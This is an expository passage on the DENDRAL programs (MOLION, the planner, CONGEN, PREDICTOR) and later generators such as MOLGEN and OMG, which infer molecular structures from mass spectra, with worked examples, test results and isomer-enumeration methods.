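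The planner first needs the mass of the unbroken molecule. Roughly 20% of spectra have no peak at that mass because hardly any molecules reach the detector intact. A program named MOLION (for "molecular ion") infers the missing mass from the fragments.

MOLION assumes that the whole molecule and at least one of its fragments lose a piece of the same mass. The gaps between fragment peaks give the masses of pieces the fragments could have lost. Adding one of these masses to that of a heavy fragment may therefore give the mass of the whole molecule.

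Lindsay and colleagues trace how the program analyzes the spectrum of a butyl ester of dimethylmalonic acid. The ester has a mass of 244, and its spectrum has twelve peaks, at 41, 57, 59, 70, 73, 88, 115, 133, 143, 144, 171 and 189.

1. MOLION looks for the longest series of peaks that differ by multiples of 14, the mass of a CH₂ group. Here the series is 59, 73, 115, 143 and 171. In compounds of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, a series of odd masses means that the whole molecule has an even mass. The heaviest peak, 189, is odd, so it must be a fragment.
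2. The program calculates the difference between every pair of peaks and discards impossible losses. No group of atoms in an organic molecule has a mass between 4 and 11, for instance. It then adds the masses in the lower half of the spectrum, since those pieces may also have broken off, and makes some allowance for hydrogen atoms that move. This leaves 48 possible losses.
3. It adds each loss to each of the six heaviest peaks, which gives 288 sums. Removing odd sums, sums below 189 and repeats leaves 46 candidate masses.
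4. It checks what each candidate would have to lose to produce the three heaviest peaks. A molecule of mass 198 would have to lose 9 to give the peak at 189, which is impossible. Eighteen candidates pass.
5. It ranks the survivors by the strength of the peaks that support them. The mass 244 comes first, with support from 189 + 55, 171 + 73, 143 + 101 and 133 + 111.

The developers tried MOLION on 265 compounds from ten classes. The correct mass was among its top three choices for 89% of them and among its top five for 97%. For the other eight compounds, the top five were all wrong, and for one of these, tert-butyl alcohol, the program never generated the correct mass. A wrong mass leads to a wrong formula, and the generator then lists the isomers of some other compound.

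Even the correct mass may not determine the formula, since a low-resolution instrument cannot distinguish an NH₂ group from an oxygen atom. The user therefore had to give the 1980 planner the formula, often from a high-resolution spectrum.

### Rules that connect peaks to groups of atoms

DENDRAL first analysed amino acids, for which a very crude theory was enough, namely that every bond breaks, one at a time. Djerassi was intrigued but thought the theory shallow, and proposed ketones as the next test. A ketone has a carbon atom with a double bond to oxygen and single bonds to two other carbons. Human specialists find ketone spectra easy, but the program needed a theory of which bonds actually break.

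Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, give a condensed account of how a chemist taught a programmer these rules at a computer terminal. The chemist named three main processes. They are easiest to follow in 3-hexanone, CH₃–CH₂–CO–CH₂–CH₂–CH₃, which has a mass of 100:

- Alpha cleavage breaks a bond next to the C=O group. Breaking the bond on one side leaves a fragment of mass 57, and breaking the other leaves one of mass 71.
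- Each of these fragments can then lose its C=O group, with a mass of 28. This produces peaks at 29 and 43.
- In a McLafferty rearrangement, a hydrogen atom moves to the oxygen while a bond further along the chain breaks. This produces a peak at 72.

The planner uses such rules in reverse. Both alpha-cleavage fragments contain the C=O group, so their masses add up to the molecule's mass plus 28, which here is 57 + 71 = 128. Two peaks with that sum, each with a companion peak 28 lower, are evidence of a ketone.

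The early planner stored a table of functional groups, which are groups of atoms with characteristic chemical behaviour. For each group, the table gave the peaks and the relations between peaks that chemists considered diagnostic. The program went through the table and put groups that might be present on GOODLIST and those that could not be on BADLIST. The generator then treated each GOODLIST item as a superatom, so every structure it built contained that group.

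Getting the rules from the chemist was slow because mass spectrometry had no organised theory to draw on. In the sessions that Buchanan and colleagues describe, the chemist remembered two further effects only after rereading the literature on ketones, and the programmer misunderstood the McLafferty rearrangement. Moving the rules into a table helped because the chemist could then try many changes in one or two hours. The rules were still generalisations from spectra that chemists had seen, so an unusual molecule might not follow them.

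BADLIST also had a permanent part that did not depend on the spectrum. For ring-free molecules, it listed about twenty groupings of atoms that chemists considered unstable, such as three oxygen atoms in a row. These exclusions matter most for formulas with several atoms other than carbon and hydrogen. The amino acid threonine, C₄H₉NO₃, has 1,758 ring-free isomers, and 238 remain after the program removes the unstable ones. For simple amines, with one nitrogen and no double bonds, the permanent list removes nothing. The developers found no comparable set of rules for molecules with rings.

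### Amines and the number of methyl groups

After ketones, the team wrote similar rules for alcohols, ethers and amines, and noticed that the rules followed a common pattern. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Chemical Inference, VI* (Buchs, Delfino and colleagues, 1970) describes a planner that handles any ring-free compound with only single bonds and exactly one oxygen, sulfur or nitrogen atom besides its carbons and hydrogens. The planner derives its planning rules instead of taking them from a chemist.

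For an amine, the program first lists every arrangement of carbon atoms directly around the nitrogen. Each of these carbons can have one, two, three or four bonds to atoms other than hydrogen. That gives four arrangements with one carbon next to the nitrogen, ten with two and twenty with three, or 34 in all. The program leaves out trivial cases such as CH₃–NH₂ and keeps 31. That number fits if it drops the three arrangements made only of methyl groups (CH₃), which are already complete molecules. The program then predicts the peaks that each arrangement would produce through alpha cleavage, which in an amine breaks the bond just beyond the carbon next to the nitrogen. If the measured spectrum contains those peaks, the program adds the arrangement to GOODLIST.

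The largest amine in the tests was N,N-dimethyl-1-octadecylamine. It has two methyl groups and an unbranched chain of eighteen carbons on its nitrogen:

(CH₃)₂N–CH₂–(17 more carbons).

| Evidence | Remaining isomers |
|---|---|
| Formula only | 14,715,813 |
| Formula and mass spectrum | 1,284,792 |
| Formula, mass spectrum and magnetic resonance data | 1 |

The middle figure is exactly four times 321,198, the number of forms a seventeen-carbon branch can take. The planner had apparently narrowed the surroundings of the nitrogen to four arrangements and placed no constraints on the rest of the chain. A shorter amine, with a twelve-carbon chain, fits the same pattern. Its spectrum left 4,952 isomers, four times the 1,238 forms of an eleven-carbon branch.

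The reason is alpha cleavage, which in these amines breaks the bond between the first and second carbons of the chain. The charged fragment is (CH₃)₂N–CH₂, with a mass of 58, and the other seventeen carbons come away as one uncharged piece whose mass is the same however it branches. A mass of 58 doesn't identify the charged fragment either, since CH₃–NH–CH–CH₃, for instance, has the same mass.

Proton nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) measures something different. It places the sample in a strong magnetic field and records radio signals from the hydrogen nuclei. The frequency of each signal depends on the atoms nearby, so a chemist can tell how many methyl groups a molecule has. In a ring-free molecule with only single bonds, every carbon chain ends in a methyl group, and every fork in the chain adds another end. If the seventeen carbons have only one end, they must form a straight chain,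 which is just one of their 321,198 possible forms. Methyl groups on nitrogen also give signals at a different position from those on carbon, which helps to choose among the four arrangements. (Lindsay and colleagues put the number of methyl groups in the NMR reading at two. The molecule has three, two on the nitrogen and one at the end of the chain.)

The two instruments thus provide information about different parts of the molecule. A second mass spectrum of the same compound would have added much less.

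The fall to a single isomer is also especially favourable because the molecule is unbranched. N,N-dimethyl-2-ethylhexylamine, whose chain has one fork, is harder. The mass spectrum reduces its formula's 1,238 isomers to 156, and the NMR data reduce them to nine. The seven carbons beyond the first CH₂ have two ends, so they contain one fork, but the number of ends doesn't show where it is. If the fork is at the first of the seven carbons, the other six can form two tails in three ways. Forks at the second, third, fourth and fifth carbons allow two, two, one and one, for a total of nine. Most of the amines in the tests had unbranched chains, and for these the program usually reached a single structure.

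The mass spectrum and the general rule about alpha cleavage supplied the constraints around the nitrogen. People worked out the number of methyl groups by hand from the NMR data and entered it.

### Estrogens and their breaks

Estrogens are steroid hormones that share a skeleton of eighteen carbon atoms, most of them in four connected rings. Chemists number the carbons from 1 to 18. When chemists identify an estrogen, they usually already know the skeleton and want to find out where the additional atoms are.

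For this task, the chemist describes how the skeleton breaks apart. A break is a set of bonds that break together, with a note of which piece carries the charge and how many hydrogen atoms may move. The estrogen study used five:

| Break | Skeleton carbons in the charged fragment |
|---|---|
| B | 1 to 14, and 18 |
| C | 1 to 10, 14 and 15 |
| D | 1 to 10, 14, 15 and 16 |
| E | 1 to 11 |
| F | 1 to 10 |

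Suppose the unknown is estradiol, C₁₈H₂₄O₂, which has oxygen atoms at positions 3 and 17. Break B produces a fragment with fifteen carbons and either 17 or 18 hydrogens. The fragment may carry neither oxygen, one or both, so there are six possible ions. The planner looks for all six in the spectrum and adds up the evidence for each number of oxygens. It does the same for the other breaks. For estradiol, the strongest evidence should be for one oxygen in every case, and the planner can then reason as follows:

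1. By break F, one oxygen is on carbons 1 to 10. The other must be on carbons 11 to 18.
2. By break E, the second oxygen is not on carbon 11, because that fragment would then have two oxygens.
3. By break D, it is not on carbons 14, 15 or 16.
4. By break B, it is not on carbons 12, 13 or 18.
5. The only position left is carbon 17.

The spectrum doesn't show where the first oxygen is within carbons 1 to 10. A chemist who knows the sample comes from a natural source can require an oxygen on carbon 3, where natural estrogens typically have one. The chemist also supplied the skeleton and the breaks, so only the number of oxygens on each fragment came from the spectrum.

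When no structure is consistent with the best-supported fragments, the planner relaxes its requirements on the evidence and tries again. In the estrogen study, the second pass loosened the interpretation of break B, and the third accepted all the evidence for every break. Users could control this order, for instance by relaxing the requirements for breaks C and D first because those breaks were less reliable.

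Lindsay and colleagues list the results for 45 estrogens, nearly all of known structure:

| Result | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| One structure, correct | 27 |
| Two to five structures, including the correct one | 9 |
| One structure, wrong | 5 |
| Two structures, both wrong | 1 |
| No structure | 1 |
| No verdict | 2 |

The output included the correct structure in 36 of the 45 cases. One of the two cases without a verdict involved a sample that turned out to be mislabeled. The planner's analysis indicated that the sample had an extra ring or double bond.

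The most worrying errors are the five cases in which the planner returned a single structure and that structure was wrong. A single structure looks like a definite identification. The planner returned one 32 times, and nothing in the output distinguished the five wrong ones from the 27 correct ones. Three of the five came from the first pass, before the program had relaxed any requirements. Relaxation could not have corrected them, because the planner relaxes its requirements only when it finds no structure at all. The program's failure on the hormone equilenin was less harmful, because it still had no structure after three passes and the chemist could see that something was wrong.

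The errors also look systematic. Two of the five wrong answers were for compounds with methyl groups on carbons 1 and 2, and the other three were for compounds with a methoxy group (O–CH₃) on carbon 3 and a hydroxyl group (OH) on carbon 11 or 15. This is probably because the five breaks describe these compounds badly. If so, the chemist would have needed better rules, and cleaner spectra would not have helped.

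The planner's strength was its thoroughness. It could analyse unseparated mixtures of estrogens by checking every break for every possible molecular mass, which was too much bookkeeping to do properly by hand. In one mixture, a conventional analysis had found two compounds, estrone and 2-methoxyestrone. The planner found both and proposed structures for three masses that the conventional analysis had not reported. The published comparison doesn't establish whether those three compounds were present.

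A chemist who knew a class of simple compounds might spend one or two weeks choosing the planner's rules for that class, although entering them took only minutes. Complex classes such as the estrogens could take one or two months if the program itself needed changes. If nobody knew how a class of molecules broke apart, chemists had to supply the constraints without the planner.

### The constraints in CONGEN

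CONGEN, short for "constrained generator", was the program they used for this. It contains the full generator for molecules with and without rings, and it takes its constraints from a chemist at a terminal. The chemist can draw on any source, such as spectra, chemical reactions or the history of the sample, as long as the conclusion is a statement about the molecular graph. The main types of constraint are:

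- **Superatoms:** The chemist defines a group of atoms and states how often it must occur.
- **Substructures:** The chemist can forbid a group or require an exact number of copies.
- **Rings:** The chemist can forbid or require rings of a given size. The same command controls double bonds, which count as rings of two atoms.
- **Hydrogens:** The chemist can set a range for the number of hydrogens on a particular atom, or an exact total for a type of atom.

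Lindsay and colleagues print a complete session for an unknown compound with the formula C₁₂H₁₄O. The chemist defines two superatoms. Z is a ring of five carbons, one double-bonded to oxygen, and V is a pair of double-bonded carbons. Every candidate must contain at least one Z and two Vs.

The superatom Z uses five carbons and the only oxygen, and the two V superatoms use four more carbons. Three carbons remain, so the generator has six units to connect instead of thirteen atoms. Z also needs at least five hydrogens, which leaves nine to place.

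| Step | Constraints | Structures |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Z, the two Vs and the three carbons | No methyl groups. Each of the three carbons has at least one hydrogen. No bond between the two Vs, and no CH or CH₂ group directly between them. No bond from Z to itself. No rings of three or four atoms. Exactly three double bonds, and four hydrogens on the Vs. | 18 |
| Replace Z with its atoms | No CH or CH₂ group directly between a V and the C=O group. No rings of three or four atoms. | 29 |
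| Replace the Vs with their atoms | Exactly two carbons without hydrogen. No rings of three or four atoms. | 47 |

The number of structures rises from 18 to 47 even though the chemist keeps adding constraints, because one intermediate structure can become several when the program expands a superatom, as with C₁₀H₁₉N. The new constraints remove some of these structures, but fewer than the expansion adds.

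The program also can't check some constraints until it has expanded a superatom. For example, the rule about groups between a V and the C=O group concerns a particular atom inside Z that becomes visible only when the program expands Z.

In this session, the chemist entered every constraint, including conclusions drawn from measurements, and CONGEN did not interpret a spectrum. The numbers of hydrogens next to the C=O group and on the double bonds are the kind of information that NMR provides. The ban on rings of three or four atoms may have come from chemical judgement, because such small rings are strained and less common. CONGEN removes any structure that violates a constraint, whether the constraint came from a measurement or an assumption.

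*The DENDRAL Project* (Djerassi, Smith and colleagues, 1982) describes the later programs as highly interactive, with the chemist and the program deriving the candidates together. Entering a typical CONGEN problem took between 2 and 20 minutes.

### Pruning during generation

Generating every C₁₂H₁₄O isomer and then filtering the list would leave the same structures but take much more work. Suppose the generator joins the two Vs at an early stage. Later steps only add atoms and bonds, so every molecule built from that partial structure will contain the forbidden bond. By rejecting the partial structure, the program avoids building any of them. A program that filtered afterwards would have to build and reject each one separately.

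Superatoms save even more work because the generator never builds a structure that lacks the required group. For the large amine, a filter would have had to examine 14,715,813 completed molecules to narrow them to one. CONGEN worked well on problems with eight to ten building blocks. If a chemist could combine most of a molecule into large superatoms, the program could handle structures with fifty or more atoms.

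The generator can safely reject a partial structure only if later steps cannot repair its fault. A forbidden bond between two Vs is permanent, but a missing required group may still appear as the program adds atoms.

Chemists sometimes think of a constraint only after seeing the candidates. A companion program, EXAMINE, let them search a finished list for particular features. In one example, a chemist searched 32 candidates for a triple bond between carbons and found four that had one. Removing them left 28. Filtering a list this short takes hardly any computing time.

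### Substructures that share atoms

Treating required groups as superatoms creates a problem when two of them share atoms. Suppose a chemist has evidence that C₃H₈O contains two groups, C–C–O and C–O–C. As separate superatoms, they would need four carbons and two oxygens. The formula has only three carbons and one oxygen, so the generator would find no structure. But methoxyethane, CH₃–CH₂–O–CH₃, contains both groups, which share its oxygen and one of its carbons.

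This situation is common because chemists often draw conclusions about the same part of a molecule from different measurements. One solution is to make one group a superatom and treat the other as a substructure that the finished molecule must contain. The generator can then build molecules in which the two groups share atoms. This works, but the second group no longer reduces the number of building blocks, and the chemist has to decide which groups might overlap.

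Yirik and Steinbeck credit CONGEN with handling overlapping substructures well. The DENDRAL team still made overlap the central feature of a later program, GENOA (structure generation with overlapping atoms), which included CONGEN as a component.

In the mid-1970s the team had already tested a related idea in MDGGEN, an experimental program that needed no rules for a particular class of compounds. Each peak in a spectrum represents a division of the molecule into a fragment and the rest, and MDGGEN combined these divisions in every consistent way. For example, if C₄H₁₀O gives the fragments C₃H₇O, C₄H₉ and C₂H₅O, and each comes from breaking one single bond, the molecule must be able to lose CH₃, OH and C₂H₅ groups. Only 1-butanol and 2-butanol allow all three losses. If the instrument gives only whole-number masses, other formulas also fit and the number of possible structures rises to six.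 The program had little practical use because real molecules also break in more complicated ways.

GOODLIST and BADLIST outlasted DENDRAL. Kerber still uses both terms for version 5.0 of the generator MOLGEN.

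## Ranking the surviving candidates

Planning usually leaves more than one structure on the list, and Lindsay and colleagues give two reasons why no planner could prevent this. First, some tests apply only to finished structures, or to several of them at once. A ranking, for example, compares candidates with each other, so GOODLIST and BADLIST cannot express it. Second, some tests are so expensive that they make sense only when few candidates remain, such as a special experiment to find out which ion broke up to produce which fragment.

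DENDRAL's tester, a program called PREDICTOR, works in the opposite direction from the planner, from a complete structure to its spectrum.

### How PREDICTOR breaks a molecule

PREDICTOR's knowledge consists of rules with two parts, a situation and an action. The situation describes a group of atoms, such as a ketone's C=O with a carbon on either side. The action lists the bonds that break when that group is present, the hydrogens that move, and the abundance of each new ion relative to the ion it came from. The program applies the rules as follows:

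1. It puts the whole ionised molecule on a list.
2. It takes the next ion on the list, applies every rule that fits, and adds the resulting ions to the end of the list.
3. It records the mass and abundance of the ion it has just processed.
4. It repeats these steps until the list runs out or the fragments reach a set limit, usually two breaks in succession.

If several routes lead to the same mass, the program adds their abundances together.

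Lindsay and colleagues run PREDICTOR on estradiol, using the five estrogen breaks from the planner. Each break allows two different hydrogen transfers, so it gives two peaks. The predicted masses are 213 and 214 for break B, 172 and 173 for C, 185 and 186 for D, 159 and 160 for E, and 145 and 146 for F. (The printed run starts from a molecule of mass 271 instead of 272, because the typed input leaves a hydrogen off carbon 17. None of the five fragments contains that carbon, so the error doesn't affect them.)

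If the second oxygen is on carbon 16 instead of 17, the two peaks from break D move up by the mass of an oxygen atom, to 201 and 202, because that fragment includes carbon 16. The measured spectrum can then distinguish the two structures. But with these rules PREDICTOR, like the planner, cannot locate the first oxygen, because moving it from carbon 3 to carbon 2 changes none of the ten peaks.

### Three theories of fragmentation

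How well PREDICTOR separates candidates depends on its rules. The project had three kinds, ranging from crude rules for any molecule to detailed rules for one family.

The zero-order theory is the crude one from the amino-acid work, which assumes that every bond breaks. In that work, the generator applied the theory while building structures, because a full prediction for each one would have taken too long. According to Buchanan and colleagues, the generator worked out the two pieces that would result from breaking each single bond and required at least one of them to appear in the spectrum, with an exception for pieces lighter than 30 mass units. The rule suited amino acids because they lack long, unbranched hydrocarbon chains. In other molecules, a bond that rarely breaks may leave no significant peak, and the rule could then reject the right structure.

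The half-order theory excludes implausible bond breaks. A chemist might forbid the program from breaking double or triple bonds, breaking two bonds at the same carbon, breaking more than three bonds in total, or moving more than two hydrogens. The theory does not model the chemical mechanism, so it applies to almost any molecule.

Lindsay and colleagues tested the ranking on monoketoandrostanes, steroids that share a skeleton and differ only in the position of one C=O group. There are 11 possible positions, and the team had spectra for 10 of the compounds. The program MSRANK gave each candidate credit for every measured peak that the theory could explain, with more credit for heavy and abundant ions. The right structure had the top score for seven of the 10 spectra, but it tied with other candidates for five of those. The theory could not distinguish among positions 1 to 4, or among positions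 15 to 17.

Chemists could refine the half-order theory by giving each type of break a plausibility between 0 and 1. MSRANK multiplied the credit for a peak by the plausibility of its best explanation, so a structure scored higher if one simple break could produce the peak than if it took several. With these weights, the program could typically reject between half and two-thirds of a set of isomers.

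Class-specific rules state which bonds break in a family of compounds and which hydrogens move with each break. Chemists wrote such rules for the macrolide antibiotics, whose molecules contain a large ring. To test the rules, the team took five known macrolides and had CONGEN generate isomers of each with the same ring skeleton but with side groups and a double bond in other positions. They ranked each macrolide's isomers against its spectrum. The table shows how many isomers fit the spectrum equally well.

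| Known compound | Isomers | Half-order theory | Class-specific rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-dehydro-methynolide | 60 | 5 | 2 |
| Methynolide | 105 | 28 | 1 |
| Neomethynolide | 105 | 4 | 2 |
| Dihydro-methynolide | 105 | 27 | 5 |
| Dihydro-neomethynolide | 105 | 10 | 5 |

The half-order theory removed most of the isomers but never identified the compound. The class-specific rules identified the compound once, for methynolide, and left at most five candidates in the other cases. These rules required earlier study of the same family of compounds, so for an unfamiliar family a chemist had only the half-order theory, which left larger groups of tied candidates.

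### Comparing the prediction with the measurement

Even a good prediction doesn't match the whole spectrum. Buchanan and colleagues print the output of an early PREDICTOR for 4-octanone, a ketone with eight carbons, with peak heights as percentages of the tallest peak.

| Mass | Predicted height | Measured height |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 100 | 100 |
| 57 | 88 | 92 |
| 58 | 22 | 56 |
| 71 | 100 | 91 |
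| 85 | 88 | 60 |
| 86 | 22 | 23 |
| 128 | 14 | 13 |

All seven predicted peaks appear in the measured spectrum, although the heights at masses 58 and 85 are far from the predicted values. The measured spectrum also has many peaks that the program did not predict, including one at mass 41 with a height of 48. Buchanan and colleagues considered these extra peaks of little value for identifying the molecule.

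The early program compared spectra in two stages. PREDICTOR marked the theoretically most important peaks in each candidate's predicted spectrum, such as those from alpha cleavage. The program rejected any candidate with a marked peak that was missing from the recorded spectrum. It then ranked the remaining candidates by their number of marked peaks. For 4-octanone, the generator had produced one other candidate, 2-methylheptan-4-one. PREDICTOR predicted a peak at mass 100 for this molecule, but the recorded spectrum had no such peak, so the program rejected the candidate.

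The same method failed on 3-octanone. Planning left three candidates, including the correct one, but 5-methylheptan-3-one, a branched ketone, ranked first with a score of 5 to 3-octanone's 4. The difference was a peak at mass 72, which PREDICTOR predicted for 5-methylheptan-3-one but not for 3-octanone. This was a gap in its theory, because 3-octanone does produce the peak, through the McLafferty rearrangement. The planner had already used a high peak at 72 as a sign of this type of ketone.

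In later work the team scored each rule separately. A rule R has a weight S(R), which is larger for heavier ions, and a count K(R). The count is the number of peaks the rule correctly predicts for the candidate, or −1 if it predicts peaks and none appears. The candidate's score is the sum of S(R) × K(R) over all rules.

For example, suppose three rules have weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. If the spectrum contains two peaks predicted by the first rule, one predicted by the second and none predicted by the third, the score is 1.6 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.7.

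A candidate loses points when its predicted peaks are missing from the spectrum, but not when the spectrum contains peaks it failed to predict. Lindsay and colleagues justify this asymmetry by saying they chose rules that hold generally, so a missing peak is evidence against the candidate. They did not expect those rules to cover every process in the instrument, so even the right structure will leave some peaks unexplained. An unexplained peak can still affect the ranking because a rival that predicts it gains points, as happened with 3-octanone.

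The team tried several scoring formulas, including some that gave extra weight to missing peaks, and found that simple ones worked about as well as complicated ones. The quality of the fragmentation rules mattered much more.

### Amino acids and ketones

The first tests used five amino acids and no planner. In the table, "possible" structures obey valence rules, "plausible" ones also avoid the permanent BADLIST, and "generated" ones pass the zero-order theory as well.

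| Amino acid | Possible | Plausible | Generated | Rejected by the tester | Rank of the right structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glycine | 38 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 1st |
| Alanine | 216 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 1st |
| Serine | 324 | 40 | 10 | 9 | 1st |
| Threonine | 1,758 | 238 | 2 | 0 | 1st |
| Leucine | about 10,000 | 3,275 | 288 | 277 | tied for 2nd |

For glycine and serine, the tester eliminated every wrong candidate. For leucine, it rejected 277 of 288 candidates. Leucine was among the 11 that remained, but at least one wrong structure scored higher, so a chemist who accepted the top candidate would have misidentified the compound.

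The results for ketones look better. In tests on twelve ketones, the right structure ranked first ten times and tied for first twice. 3-octanone, which had ranked below another candidate in the early run, now came first of four. But the planner had already eliminated most of the wrong structures. It left only one candidate for four of the ketones and no more than seven for any of the others. For 3-nonanone, it reduced 1,936 structures to seven before PREDICTOR ranked them.

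A tester is useful only if it adds knowledge the planner has not already applied. For the amines, Buchs and colleagues left out PREDICTOR because the planner already contained all the mass spectrometry theory they had.

### Ketoandrostanes

The ketoandrostanes were a harder test of ranking because the program had to compare every possible position of the C=O groups. It used rules that Meta-DENDRAL had learned from measured spectra. Two C=O groups and 11 positions give 55 possible diketoandrostanes, and the team ranked all of them against the spectra of nine known compounds. The right structure came first for three of the compounds, and 3rd, 4th, 6th, 8th, 9th and 16th for the other six.

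With three C=O groups there are 165 candidates, and in eight tests the right structure ranked between 3rd and 20th. These results are far better than chance, which would put the right structure near the middle of the list on average. But they may overstate how accurate the rules are. Meta-DENDRAL had learned its rules from the spectra of nine diketoandrostanes and eight triketoandrostanes, the same numbers as in the tests, so the team probably tested the rules on the compounds they were learned from.

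The learned rules did worst on the monoketoandrostanes. They singled out the compounds with the C=O group at position 7 or 11, but ranked the others anywhere from second to last. The half-order theory was less specific but more reliable overall. Lindsay and colleagues explain that the learned rules seldom mentioned the C=O group and often predicted the same ions for every candidate. A rule that accurately describes a whole family helps rank its members only if it predicts different peaks for different candidates.

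### A larger test

All these tests involved a few families that the team had studied closely. Kerber, Meringer and Rücker (2006), in *CASE via MS*, tested the general approach on 100 randomly chosen spectra of small molecules. For each molecule, they generated every isomer (1,839 on average), simulated how each would break apart, and ranked the isomers by how well their fragments could account for the measured peaks. The right structure came first in only five cases. Its average position was 0.27 on a scale from 0 (first) to 1 (last), compared with 0.5 for random ranking.

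A better theory may not improve the ranking. In one of Kerber and colleagues' examples, methyl pentanoate came 16th out of 1,313 isomers, then rose to second after they added rules for the peaks that their simulation had failed to explain. But when they applied the same rules to the 100 spectra, the average position did not improve, because extra rules allow wrong structures to explain more peaks as well as the right one. Their score also lacked DENDRAL's penalty for predicted peaks that are missing from the spectrum, which they suggest adding as a possible improvement.

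Narrowing the list before ranking can help more. In *MOLGEN-MS*, Kerber, Laue and colleagues began by using the spectrum to infer which groups of atoms were present or absent. This left 176 candidates for methyl pentanoate, and the right structure ranked first. The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies may have used different fragmentation rules.

### When candidates tie

A complete list of candidates includes the right structure, but the evidence may not be enough to identify it. Methynolide and 27 of its isomers tied under the half-order theory, yet class-specific rules separated them using the same spectrum, so the data contained information that the general theory could not use. If two molecules produce the same peaks, however, no improvement in the theory will separate them, and the chemist needs another measurement.

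PREDICTOR could help a chemist choose which further experiment to run. When an ion breaks up in flight, the instrument may record an extra peak, called a metastable peak, whose position depends on the masses of both the original ion and the fragment. This can show whether a fragment came directly from the whole molecule or from another fragment. PREDICTOR calculates where these peaks should appear for each candidate, so a chemist can check whether the expensive experiment would separate the remaining candidates before running it. For the estradiol isomers with an oxygen on carbon 2 or carbon 3, the predicted metastable peaks from the five breaks are also the same, so the chemist would need another kind of evidence.

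## When the list becomes too long to write out

A program can rank candidates only after it has generated them, and the number of candidates grows much faster than the molecule.

### How the number of isomers grows

Simple amines make the growth easy to follow because a chemist can calculate their number without writing out their structures. The nitrogen atom has three places for carbon branches, and a place without a branch holds a hydrogen. The first carbon of a branch also has three free places, so an amine with n carbons has as many isomers as a branch with n + 1 carbons has forms. For example, there are eight amines with four carbons and eight branches with five.

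Meringer, in *Structure Enumeration and Sampling*, gives a formula that calculates each of these numbers from the smaller ones:

A(x) = 1 + x[A(x)³ + 3A(x)A(x²) + 2A(x³)]/6

The coefficient of xⁿ in A(x) is the number of forms of an n-carbon branch, and the 1 at the start stands for an empty place. The bracket comes from applying Burnside's lemma to three interchangeable places. Leaving the places alone preserves every choice of branches, each of the three swaps preserves the choices where the two branches it swaps are equal, and each of the two rotations preserves the choices where all three branches are equal. The x in front of the bracket adds the first carbon.

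| Carbons in the amine | Isomers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 17 |
| 10 | 1,238 |
| 15 | 124,906 |
| 20 | 14,715,813 |

Near the bottom of the table, each extra carbon multiplies the number by about 2.6.

Rings, double bonds and a mixture of elements make the lists far longer. The formula C₈H₆N₂O has eleven non-hydrogen atoms, the same as an amine with ten carbons, but it has 109,240,025 isomers. Kerber, Laue and colleagues obtained this figure with the generator MOLGEN in *Molecules in Silico* (2005). They also generated every possible molecule of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen with at least one carbon and a mass of up to 150. They then counted how many of these appeared in Beilstein, a database of known organic compounds, and how many had a mass spectrum in a large library. The masses in this table are one CH₂ group apart.

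| Mass | Possible structures | Known compounds | With a library spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33,627 | 710 | 154 |
| 114 | 450,823 | 1,724 | 250 |
| 128 | 7,151,422 | 3,149 | 344 |
| 142 | 128,022,986 | 5,393 | 350 |

Each step multiplies the number of possible structures by more than the step before, first by 13, then by 16 and then by 18.

### Why faster programs gain only a few atoms

MOLGEN took three and a half minutes to list the isomers of C₈H₆N₂O, at about 520,000 structures per second. Kerber and colleagues point out that even a highly optimised generator produces a roughly constant number of isomers per second, while the number required grows with every added atom.

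If each added group of atoms multiplies the list by g, a program that runs s times faster can handle log s / log g more groups in the same time. A thousandfold gain in speed adds about seven carbons to the largest amine the program can handle. For the molecules in the second table, where g has reached 18, it adds just over two CH₂ groups.

### Orderly generation

Programmers have made generators much faster since DENDRAL. DENDRAL's method for rings needed a stored catalogue of vertex graphs. According to Meringer, its many rounds of dividing and labelling atoms also made it hard to apply constraints efficiently while building structures. In 1978 Ronald Read and Igor Faradzev independently published orderly generation, a method without these drawbacks.

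The method puts all graphs in a fixed order and keeps only the earliest version of each. Meringer illustrates it with three numbered points. The possible lines between them, in order, are 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3. Graphs are compared line by line, like words in a dictionary, and the program may add only lines that come after those already present:

1. The program starts with no lines and keeps this graph.
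2. It adds 1–2. This is the earliest graph with one line, so the program keeps it.
3. It adds 1–3, which gives the earliest graph with two lines. Adding 2–3 as well gives the triangle. The program keeps both.
4. It goes back to 1–2 and adds 2–3. Renumbering the points turns this graph into the one with lines 1–2 and 1–3, which comes earlier, so the program rejects it.
5. It tries 1–3 alone and 2–3 alone. Both are later versions of 1–2, so the program rejects them and doesn't extend them.

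The program keeps four graphs, with zero, one, two and three lines. It never builds the eighth numbered graph, with lines 1–3 and 2–3, because it has already rejected the graph with only line 1–3. This saves little with three points, but ten points have 2⁴⁵ numbered graphs, or about 35 trillion.

Rejecting a graph this early is safe because, as Read and Faradzev proved, every earliest version with q lines contains an earliest version with q − 1 lines. The program can therefore reach every graph it should keep by extending graphs it has kept. It tests each graph on its own, so it doesn't have to store earlier results and search them for duplicates.

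MOLGEN, developed by mathematicians at the University of Bayreuth, applies this idea to molecules. It represents a molecule as a table with one row and one column for each non-hydrogen atom, where each entry gives the number of bonds between two atoms. It then tests whether renumbering the atoms would give a table with higher priority. It only needs to consider renumberings that exchange atoms of the same type. For six carbons and two oxygens, this reduces the number of renumberings from 40,320 to at most 1,440.

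Avoiding duplicates matters less when a chemist has many constraints and expects only a few structures. MOLGEN 4.0 therefore dropped orderly generation. Its next step depended on which constraints would narrow the search most, and it stored the canonical form of each result to catch repeats. Meringer considered this version the best suited to structure elucidation at the time. Kerber and his co-workers then designed MOLGEN 5 to combine the speed of version 3.5 with the flexibility of version 4.

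### Canonical augmentation

MOLGEN is commercial and closed-source. *OMG* (Peironcely, Rojas-Chertó and colleagues, 2012) presented an open-source alternative. The program uses canonical augmentation, a method by the mathematician Brendan McKay that allows only one route to each structure.

Suppose the program builds ethanol's skeleton, C–C–O, from two carbons and an oxygen. It could add the C–C bond or the C–O bond first, so two routes lead to the same molecule. After adding a bond, the program puts the new structure into canonical form, which orders its bonds the same way regardless of the route. It then removes the last bond in that order and accepts the new structure only if this restores the one it just extended. If C–O is the last bond, the program accepts ethanol when it started from C–C and rejects it when it started from C–O. Repeatedly removing the last bond traces every molecule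 back to separate atoms along exactly one route, so the program misses none.

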